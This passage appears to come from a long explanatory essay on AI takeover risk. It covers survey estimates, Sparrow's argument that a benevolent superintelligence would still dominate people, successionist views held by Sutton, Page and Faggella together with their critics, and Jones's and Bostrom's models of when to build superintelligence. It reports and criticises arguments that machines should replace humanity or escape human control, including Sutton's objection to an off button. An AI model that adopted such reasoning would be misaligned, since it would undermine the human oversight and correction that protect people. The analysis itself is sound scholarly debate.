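| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a cause seems to make the disaster easier to imagine, so the difference between 5% and 10% isn't meaningful. The 85% who didn't answer might also have given quite different figures, and all the responses predate the events of 2026. The safest conclusion is that many researchers think the risk is serious, since at least a third of each group put the probability at 10% or more.

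In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months but barely changed their estimates. However, the superforecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so that July.

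The structure of the argument explains part of the disagreement, because moderate differences about each premise multiply into a large difference about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at 41%, while someone who gives each 30% arrives at less than 1%. This calculation leaves out any route to takeover that doesn't depend on these premises, such as people deliberately handing over power.

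### Would a kind superintelligence be any better?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a superintelligence would be a disaster even if researchers solved the problem in the third premise and it cared about people. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that computers that got control might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Most people who work on alignment try to make it more likely that a superintelligence would treat us well, but Sparrow objects to our being pets at all.

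He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis.
2. Interference is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as they themselves judge those interests.
3. Nothing would force a superintelligence to do this, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
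4. So it would dominate us, however kindly it behaved.
5. People who live under domination aren't free.

Sparrow thinks we would be unfree under a superintelligence even if we never felt afraid of it. He expects us to defer to it, as a tenant might defer to a landlord who can evict her tomorrow without giving a reason. Even if the landlord is fond of her and has never evicted her, she laughs at his jokes and thinks twice before complaining about the boiler.

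One reply is that legitimate constraints could prevent domination. Pettit doesn't think that citizens of a well-run democracy are dominated, even though their government has an army that could crush any of them, because they can contest what it does in courts, in elections and in public. People could also give a superintelligence a constitution, which might require it to explain its decisions and to stop whenever an elected body told it to.

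Sparrow answers that citizens' objections have force because citizens can, in the end, overthrow a government. If people could also overthrow the machine, they would still have more power than it, and it would be a very useful tool rather than the master he fears. If they couldn't, the constitution would bind the machine only as long as it chose to obey. This seems right, and it means the reply works only if power does not follow capability.

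Perhaps the constraint could be built into the machine, so that it could never want to act against us. Sparrow admits that this case stretches his intuitions about freedom. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that it would count as an agent if they did. He also points out that if its fixed idea of our interests turned out to be mistaken, nobody could correct it. Even if the founding generation chose the constraints fairly, their grandchildren would live under constraints they had no power to change.

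Another possibility is to build several superintelligences that check one another. People would then be like a small country between two empires. Small countries have sometimes kept a good deal of freedom that way, but they tend to lose it when the empires reach an agreement.

One of Conitzer's stories about ants raises a further difficulty for every version of the constitution. People set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they could understand everything that people understand. The council is conscientious, but the ants can't challenge its decisions because they can't follow them. Pettit's test requires that people can contest a decision effectively, so a right of appeal does little to meet it if nobody can tell when to appeal.

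Still, domination is a matter of degree, and Sparrow's argument doesn't establish how much it should count against other things. Billions of people already live at the mercy of a few nuclear-armed presidents they can't vote out, and most of them don't think of themselves as slaves. A parent whose child is dying of leukaemia might happily accept a benevolent master who could cure the child. Sparrow grants that there may be cases where we should agree to become AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

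So alignment answers the fear that a superintelligence would kill us, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's argument. Constraints do answer it when machines are less powerful and people can still understand them and switch them off.

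## Loyalty to intelligence rather than to humanity

Most people who argue about a machine takeover agree that it would be bad and disagree about how likely it is, but a few AI researchers think it might not be bad. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity. Its supporters usually value something people have, such as intelligence or consciousness, more than people themselves, and they expect machines to develop it further. An engineer loyal to intelligence might therefore see a machine that outlived us all as a success, even though an engineer loyal to humanity would see it as the worst possible failure.

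### Moravec, de Garis and Sutton

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its most popular image in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to work for people for a time and then go their own way, like grown children, while humanity faded out. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him saying he was less alarmed than many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He also hoped they would give us a comfortable retirement before then.

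Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later in China, expected a war over whether to build godlike machines. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he divided people into Cosmists, who want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, and Terrans, who would go to war to stop them. He thought the war might kill billions of people this century. He counted himself a Cosmist, though an uneasy one. Unlike Moravec, he assumed that many people would refuse to give up their place to machines.

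Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who received the Turing Award in 2025, supposed in a 2015 talk that AI kills us all, and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". *Can Humanity Survive AI*, an article in the magazine Jacobin, reports both statements and a reply from Yoshua Bengio, who thought that people like Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity.

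Sutton was more cautious when speaking to David A. Price, whose 2025 essay in The Wall Street Journal called such people "Cheerful Apocalyptics". He saw nothing sacred in human DNA. He thought our disappearance "would be OK" if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but he didn't claim that we were. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts from the essay.

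### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known successionist remarks are secondhand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* places the argument at a birthday party for Musk in 2015. Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should let the best minds win.

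Musk gave his own version under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Roytburg's (2026) *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, he told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports that Musk also said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

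The story suited Musk because it supported his claim that he had founded OpenAI for humanity's benefit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury ruled against him in May, but the verdict doesn't show whether he remembered the conversation correctly. Tegmark's book also includes the insult and Page's enthusiasm for digital life. The passages the press quotes don't show Page accepting human extinction, so we have only Musk's word for that.

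Musk has since confused people who thought they knew which side he was on. On 5 October 2026 he posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was a great success condition for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading the main system and is then no longer needed. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) interprets the post as successionism. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus concluded the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines.

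Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had used the same phrase in 2017. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that people could either be the bootloader and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or find a way to merge with the machines, which he thought gave us the best chance of surviving. Musk's post leaves out what happens to the bootloader afterwards, and on 1 December he said he wants a future in which both humanity and AI thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). So the post is weak evidence that he wants people gone, though it would be an odd post if he was still angry with Page.

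### The Worthy Successor meetings

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organizes meetings about what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the one he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if machines could spread the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, we should let them.

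People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. That doesn't show they agreed with him, and some of the guests wanted to improve the human species or merge it with machines. But over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said AI models have learned from human writing, so in a sense the human spirit would live on.

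It is hard to tell how common the view is, because those who describe it judge by the people they have met. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who often hears it from AI researchers at dinners and parties, told Price that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. Vox says it is not a fringe view. Yet when Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the New York meeting that AI should just be a tool for people, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

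Reporters can also mistake resignation for support. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at one of the big AI companies who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everybody dying. Critics call the plan to let machines take charge "handoverism", and Axios reported that rival executives saw it as a common view inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei denied holding this view and called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in a statement reproduced in the blog post *Being Against Handoverism*. A machine that governs people has not replaced them, though its rule may be wrong for other reasons, and Sparrow would say that it had made them pets.

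### Four claims that people run together

A survey of AI researchers would have to ask about at least these claims separately:

1. A machine could have moral status.
2. A machine's interests could count as much as a person's.
3. It would be permissible for machines to replace us.
4. It would be good for machines to replace us.

Each claim is harder to defend than the one before it. If somebody builds a machine that can feel pain, its interests matter, but they might matter less than yours, as most people think a mouse's do. If its pain matters exactly as much as yours, nobody may torture it for fun, but it doesn't follow that it may take your house. Your neighbour's interests also count as much as yours, and he may not kill you and take your house. If anything, that equality is a reason for both of you to go on living.

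People's permission doesn't make replacing humanity good either. If every couple on Earth freely decided not to have children, they might wrong nobody, but the end of humanity could still be a terrible loss.

Kulveit, who works on AI safety, complains that successionists argue that some kind of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, then act as if they had established the much bolder claim that whatever succession we get by not preventing it would be good. A wiser humanity might decide in a thousand years to be succeeded by machines that it understood well, but that possibility gives us no reason to welcome whatever a few companies build in the next ten years.

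### Intelligence, consciousness and goodness

A being that feels nothing probably can't be harmed in the way a person can, so the case for a machine's moral status depends largely on whether it is conscious. Intelligence is poor evidence of consciousness. Chess programs beat every human player, yet nobody worries that they suffer. A newborn baby can obviously suffer, although it can't play any game.

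In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with a list of features that scientific theories link to consciousness. They judged that no system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. Much more capable systems exist now, and the theories still conflict, so it would be rash to be confident about whether today's systems are conscious.

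Asking a machine whether it is conscious doesn't help much. Kulveit points out that chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can gain protection and resources from their users, while AI companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. We should therefore expect machines to give both answers whether or not any of them feels anything.

The mistake could be very serious. If brilliant machines with no experiences replaced us, they might build wonderful cities, but nobody would be there to enjoy them, and Faggella's flame would have gone out. Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children.

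Even a conscious machine might be cruel, since intelligence can serve almost any goal, and many intelligent people have been cruel. Page wanted the best minds to win, but a contest selects the minds that are good at winning, which may not be the best in other ways. Sutton asked why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. One answer is that we rightly don't choose judges or babysitters for their intelligence alone.

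### Is it a prejudice to prefer people?

Page's insult has a serious argument behind it. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that equal suffering matters equally, whichever animal feels it. Applied to machines, the argument goes something like this:

1. It is wrong to count somebody's interests for less because of race or sex, because neither affects how much those interests matter.
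2. A being's species, or the material of its brain, doesn't affect this either.
3. So it is wrong to count a machine's interests for less merely because it isn't human.
4. So it is wrong to stop machines from replacing us.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true. By Musk's account, he was asking about a future in which AI wipes out all humans. A man who objects when a foreigner tries to murder him isn't showing prejudice against foreigners, because he can think the foreigner's life is worth as much as his own and still want to live.

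Successionists also tend to rank minds by intelligence, which Singer's argument rules out. Faggella hopes for a successor that stands above man "as man is above rodents", but Singer held that a rat's pain doesn't count for less just because the rat is less intelligent. If greater intelligence entitled machines to take our place, it would also entitle clever people to take the place of less clever ones, which hardly any successionist would accept.

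A successionist could answer that the richness of a being's experience is what counts, and that machines might have far richer experience than we do. This possibility is a reason to create such machines and treat them well, but it is a reason to remove us only if there isn't room for both.

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we needn't apologize for some preference for our own kind. A racist asked for his reasons usually invents something about the other race's intelligence or honesty, because race alone doesn't sound like a reason even to him. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help somebody, and most of us accept it. Williams thought there was no cosmic standard of importance for this preference to conflict with, so he didn't think that humans were the most important things in the universe.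 Vox's reporter makes a similar point against the successionists when she writes that value is "always value to someone".

Williams imagined that wise and fair-minded aliens came to Earth, learned all about us, and concluded that things here would never improve until somebody removed us. Some people might feel that they ought to side with the aliens. Williams thought the only question left to ask these people was whose side they were on.

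That question is uncomfortable because racists ask it too. Loyalty can justify a mother in feeding her own child before her neighbour's when food is short, but not in poisoning the neighbour's child to get hers a place at a better school. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify people in refusing to be replaced by machines. It doesn't show that people are better than machines, and it doesn't justify mistreating a machine that can suffer. If machines had moral status, they would presumably be equally justified in being loyal to machines, and nobody neutral would be left to settle the dispute.

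### Are the machines our children?

Moravec's image of machines as our children suggests that we needn't mind being replaced, because parents expect their children to outlive them and inherit what they own. Sutton used the same comparison to argue against controlling machines, asking Price whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off if it did the wrong thing.

Parents wouldn't want that button, but they do want to stop a child who is about to do something dreadful. They hold a toddler's hand beside a busy road, and most of them would call the police if their grown son started shooting at the neighbours. Kulveit quotes Sutton saying that we guide and teach our children until they become their own beings. This fairly describes what people who work on alignment would like to do with machines, and it fits poorly with releasing machines from human control.

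Comparing AIs to children who inherit from their parents makes replacement sound gentle, because children normally help their ageing parents and inherit after the parents die of old age, rather than killing them to inherit early. The comparison therefore supports the comfortable retirement that Moravec describes for humanity much better than the outcome in Sutton's 2015 talk, in which AI kills us all.

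The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the charge of speciesism. If the machines deserve to inherit because they are *ours*, then a person may favour her own, including her human children, who resemble her much more. Someone who thinks all such favouritism is prejudice can't consistently ask us to feel a parent's pride in machines.

The researcher at the New York party was content that machines had learned from our writing, which is even less than a family resemblance. Saving the villagers' diaries doesn't make it all right that their village burned. The diaries are worth saving, but the villagers cared about much more, including one another.

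### Would better minds make a better world?

The most careful argument for replacement comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller. He argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that:

1. If we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, and so with much better lives than ours.
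3. Those beings would need the resources that future people would otherwise use.
4. So we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

The argument requires that we lose fairly little, which rules out a massacre. It fits a last generation that lives comfortably and has no children. Even that is a large loss for many people, who regard raising children as the most important thing they do.

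The premise about resources can carry more weight than the one about better lives. Suppose that a human life uses resources $r_h$ and contains well-being $w_h$, and that a machine's life uses $r_m$ and contains $w_m$. On a fixed budget of resources, a world of machines contains more well-being in total whenever

$$\frac{w_m}{r_m} > \frac{w_h}{r_h}.$$

If a machine needs a thousandth of the resources a person does and has a life half as good, then replacing people with as many machines as those resources can support multiplies total well-being by 500. The total would rise even if each machine's life were barely worth living, provided the machines needed few enough resources. Derek Parfit called a similar result in population ethics the "Repugnant Conclusion", and many philosophers take it as a sign that adding up well-being is the wrong way to judge a world. Shiller doesn't need this version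 of the argument, since he argues for beings with better lives, but people who want to fill galaxies with minds often do.

Even if there is only a 1% chance that the machines feel anything, the expected total is still five times as large. Someone who decides by the expected total alone would therefore risk all of humanity on machines that probably feel nothing. A sensible person would wait to learn whether machines can feel, because the decision is irreversible and even a century's delay is small compared with the universe's billions of years.

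It is also doubtful that people would have to disappear to make room for machines. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines able to spread across space could leave this planet alone and still use nearly all the rest. Shiller's premise about resources holds only while people and machines have to share one planet, and in the cosmic future Faggella describes, they don't. The argument therefore mostly supports building more machines rather than having fewer people.

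Some people would reject the argument at the start because they think that we owe a good life to the people who will exist, but that a being we never create can't complain of not existing. On that view, a possible race of happy machines has no claim on us that could outweigh the wishes of anyone alive.

### Does it matter if replacement is inevitable?

Sutton says that "succession to AI is inevitable", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, argues from physics that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and turns it into entropy, and that we should help this process along. Vox quotes him as saying that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

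Nobody has shown that machines will certainly replace us, and the premises about their abilities and about what people will let them do are disputed. Even if replacement were certain, that would not justify bringing it about, just as the certainty of death does not justify murder. Nor do we have a duty to advance a process because it produces entropy. A forest fire produces plenty of entropy, and nobody thinks we have a duty to help one spread.

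If Sutton is right that people can't affect the outcome, there is also little point in telling them not to resist it. He could mean that resistance would only make the process more painful, as when a doctor advises a dying patient against one more operation. That would be reasonable advice about how to face a misfortune, but it wouldn't give people a reason to celebrate what is happening.

Even if machines were bound to inherit the Earth, people would still have a lot to decide. It would matter enormously whether this happened in ten years or ten thousand, whether the machines could feel anything, and whether they killed us first.

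### People now alive and the human species

"Humanity" can mean the roughly eight billion people who are alive, or it can mean the species, including everyone not yet born. Someone can be loyal to one much more than the other, and "replacement" covers several outcomes that affect them differently:

| What happens | People now alive | The human species |
|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | They die | Ends |
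| People freely stop having children, and machines take over afterwards | They live out their lives | Ends |
| People gradually turn themselves into machines | They survive, if uploading or merging preserves a person | Ends in its present form |
| Machines govern and people live on under them | They survive without power | Continues without power |

If you are loyal to people now alive, it may not trouble you much if humanity dies out because people choose not to have children, though you may still think the last few would be lonely. If you are loyal to the species, that outcome is nearly as bad as a massacre. The two loyalties can also lead to different views about how soon to build intelligent machines. A woman with a fatal illness may want machines that could cure her as soon as possible, but waiting another century would do the species little harm.

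Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes the AI industry, thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people accept the third outcome. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that much of Silicon Valley wants digital beings to replace our biological species, but wants those beings to be transformed versions of ourselves. People with this view may sincerely reject the idea of AI as our heir and still plan for a world without biological humans. The warning is useful, but replacing someone is morally different from letting her change, provided she chooses the change and survives it.

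Consent matters most where living people would be killed. No vote could authorize that, since a majority has no right to kill a minority, let alone everybody. Kulveit adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to use force or trickery. He also thinks the present generation has no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come after it. This seems right when a few companies impose the decision, but it is less clear when a generation chooses to have no children, because nobody has a duty to the species to become a parent.

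### Why the view spreads

Kulveit tries to explain why people believe in successionism, whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI have heard the argument that it could end in disaster, yet they build it anyway and want to think of themselves as good. This is uncomfortable, and other things make it worse, such as sadness that machines may make human achievements pointless, dread of extinction, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and a lifelong belief that technology improves the world.

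Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to spread. Successionism relieves it very well, because a builder who accepts it can believe that he is a hero, that history is on his side, and that the future will be good even if it has no people in it. Kulveit thinks nobody has to design such an ideology. People try out combinations of existing ideas, including contempt for human cruelty, sympathy for excluded groups and belief in progress, and repeat the ones that comfort them most.

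The account is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with examples rather than measurements. If it is right, the pull should be stronger the closer somebody works to advanced AI, and a survey could check that.

An explanation of why people hold a belief doesn't refute it. A doctor paid by a drug company may be too ready to believe in its new drug, but the drug may still work, so we look at the trial. Kulveit knows this. He says he considers successionism false and dangerous, and puts his arguments against it in an appendix. One commenter objected that it is bad manners to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since fear of catastrophe also gives people a heroic role and a group of friends.

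Kulveit warns his own side that people who defend humanity by insisting that AI will never be very capable will lose the argument as AI improves. He also thinks flat denials of AI's moral status are unsound. Williams's defence of humanity doesn't depend on our being cleverer than whatever might replace us, so advances in AI don't undermine it.

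## Weighing whether to build

Someone loyal to humanity might still want to build a superintelligence, because it might cure the diseases that kill most people. She may think that this possibility justifies a small risk of takeover, while her neighbour thinks it doesn't, even if they agree on how large the risk is.

### The break-even risk

Let $V$ be the value of the future if people build the machine and all goes well, and let $B$ be its value if they never build it. Suppose a catastrophe, with probability $p$, would leave nothing of value. Building then has the higher expected value if $(1-p)V > B$, so the two options are equally good when

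$$p^* = 1 - \frac{B}{V}.$$

The break-even risk $p^*$ is 50% if success would make the future twice as good, but about 9% if success would make it only 10% better. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to build, because they expect different benefits from success.

The catastrophe may also have a value above or below zero. If its value is $C$, the break-even risk becomes $(V-B)/(V-C)$. Some people might survive a takeover and live tolerably, which would make $C$ positive and raise the break-even risk. If they survived in misery, $C$ would be negative and the break-even risk would be lower. With $V=2$ and $B=1$, it falls from 50% when $C=0$ to 33% when $C=-1$.

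### Wealth and longer lives

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to put numbers on the gains. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. How much more would life be worth if AI made everyone far richer? That depends on how fast extra wealth loses its worth, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of your income adds the same amount to your well-being, however rich you already are. When $\gamma$ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's figures give

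$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

Life today scores 6, and infinite wealth would raise the score only to 7. The break-even risk for infinite wealth is therefore $1 - 6/7$, or about 14%. Jones gets half of this, 7.1%, because he assumes the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, which would give people half of the gain anyway.

The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in his model:

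| $\gamma$ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than wealth. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and the value of extra years isn't capped the way the value of extra money is. The median researcher in the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues put the risk of disaster at 5%. With $\gamma$ at 2, that risk is slightly too high to accept for 10% growth, but easily low enough to accept for another century of life.

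So it matters a great deal whether only a superintelligence could lengthen lives that much. If narrower medical programs could do it, people would get the extra years without taking the risk, and those years would belong in both $B$ and $V$.

Jones also asks how long people should keep using an AI that brings 10% growth but carries a risk of extinction every year. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the yearly risk is 1%, they should use it for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer, but would have run a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the same $\gamma$ and a yearly risk of 2%, they should switch it off immediately. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, they should stop after four and a half years. Jones says he made these risks up, and nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%. Poor people have more reason than rich people to take the risk, because extra income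 is worth more to them, but the people deciding whether to build these machines are mostly rich.

### How long to wait

Jones mostly compares using AI with not using it, but people could also build it later. Tom Houlden's online post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to include pauses. Houlden reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

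Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats timing as the main question. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, so not operating is dangerous too. His basic model rests on these assumptions:

- Only the interests of people now alive count.
- They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence.
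- If it goes well, they die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, which gives them about 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.
- Safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year.

If the choice is between now and never, the break-even risk is $1 - 40/1400$, or 97.1%. It is that high mostly because of the assumed 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the figure would be 33%.

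If people can wait, they have to balance the deaths during the delay against the fall in risk. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now (2.5%), $m_1$ the rate after success (0.07%), and $r$ the rate at which the risk shrinks. Rearranging Bostrom's formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p_{\text{launch}} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and the launch risk is 18.6%, meaning that people should launch once the chance of dying from it falls to that level. This takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If it starts at 5%, they should launch immediately.

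The next table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50%. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it, and the figures come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
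| Life after success is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety progress is very slow, launching at once is often better, because people die during the wait and little is achieved. A short delay is better when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the delay here, since it makes the 1,400 years less attractive, but it can shorten the delay if life after success is so much better that impatient people want it to start soon.

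Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after people have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and the best pause before using it is about 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He shows that developers do better with a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing safety tests, and waiting if it keeps failing them, than with a fixed launch date.

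In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom argues that older people should usually want an earlier launch than younger people, but allows that they may care about their grandchildren or people not yet born.

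The weakest assumption is that risk falls steadily. Nobody has measured $r$, and the risk doesn't fall just because time passes. If companies spent the next ten years mainly making their models more capable, the risk could easily be higher at the end. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### People not yet born

A person who cares equally about everyone who might ever live will usually want to wait much longer. For her, a 30-year delay is a small loss from a future that could last millions of years, while extinction would eliminate that future. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, on this kind of utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

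The timing model changes in a simple way. Individual deaths during the delay now hardly affect the answer, but there is a yearly risk $b$ that something else destroys humanity first, such as an engineered disease. If superintelligence would remove that danger, humanity has the best chance of surviving when people launch at

$$p_{\text{launch}} = \frac{b}{b + r}.$$

If the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is an invented 0.1% a year, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should wait about 17 years and launch when the risk from AI is 8.7%. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, draws the same general conclusion, that delay tends to make humanity safer when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and less safe when it is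 comparatively low.

In Jones's model, concern for future people can favour either caution or risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, future people gain longer lives too, and the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. The higher figure depends on treating the choice as now or never. If people could build the same machine more safely in 50 years, nearly all future generations would still live longer.

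Most people care somewhat about both the living and future generations, which suggests a delay between Bostrom's 9 years and the 38 years above, if the other numbers are right.

### Irreversible mistakes

Because nobody can correct a decision that ends humanity, there is reason to wait for more information even if building looks like the better choice today. Jones mentions work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are partly irreversible.

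The obvious reply is that death from cancer is irreversible too. Suppose a machine will either be safe or kill everyone, with even odds, and researchers can find out which by running a test. On Bostrom's figures, people now alive should wait for the test only if it takes less than about 14 months. If the machine is deadly, waiting saves each of them 40 years of life. But if it is safe, one person in 40 dies during each year of delay and misses the 1,400 years of life it would have given them.

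If success were only five times as good as the life people would otherwise have, they should wait up to eleven and a half years for the test. So the argument from irreversibility is fairly weak for someone who wants to live 1,400 years and cares only about people alive now, but much stronger for anyone who also cares about future generations.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. This could happen, but a ban, unlike extinction, would leave later generations able to reverse it if they disliked it.

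### People who never agreed to the risk

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon may operate on a patient who understands that he has a 20% chance of dying, but she may not operate on everyone in the waiting room without asking them, even if this would raise their average life expectancy. A company that launched a superintelligence would similarly be putting eight billion people, including many children, at risk without their consent.

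Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He uses this to make his model more cautious, but it is also evidence that many people wouldn't agree to maximizing life expectancy.

One reply is that nobody agreed to a ban either. A ban could take away the only chance of a cure for a man with motor neurone disease, who might gladly accept the risk. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than healthy people do. Another reply is that societies impose risks without everyone's agreement all the time. Aviation, for example, exposes people who have never flown to the risk of an aeroplane crashing into their house.

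These replies show that unanimous consent is too much to ask for. But the aeroplane threatens very few people on the ground, their government can stop it flying, and the airline can compensate their families, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong would leave nobody to compensate. Most people also think that killing someone needs a stronger justification than failing to save them, though not everyone agrees that this difference should matter so much when many lives are at stake.

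A more realistic demand is that a body answerable to the people at risk should decide. No such body exists for the whole world. A vote in the American Congress would be better than a decision by a company's board, but it would still leave out more than 95% of the people at risk.

### Machines that might suffer

All of these calculations count only the interests of people. Bostrom deliberately leaves out machines with moral status, along with other considerations that he calls "arcane". The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, puts them at the centre. His argument goes roughly like this:

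1. Every being that can suffer matters morally.
2. Some future machines may be able to suffer, and there could be far more of them than there are people.
3. We have no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering in anything but animals, so nobody can calculate this risk.
4. It is wrong to risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons.
5. So until 2050 there should be a worldwide ban on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

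This still allows intelligent machines, since a machine can be intelligent without being conscious. Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. They include being conscious and having a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences pain as its own. Engineers who could reliably block any one of the four would prevent suffering without giving up intelligence.

The number of suffering machines could be enormous because software is easy to copy. If there is a 1% chance that a model suffers and a company runs a million copies of it, the expected number of suffering beings is 10,000. Companies might even have a motive to create them. Metzinger suggests that a machine might learn faster if it suffered when it failed and couldn't switch the feeling off.

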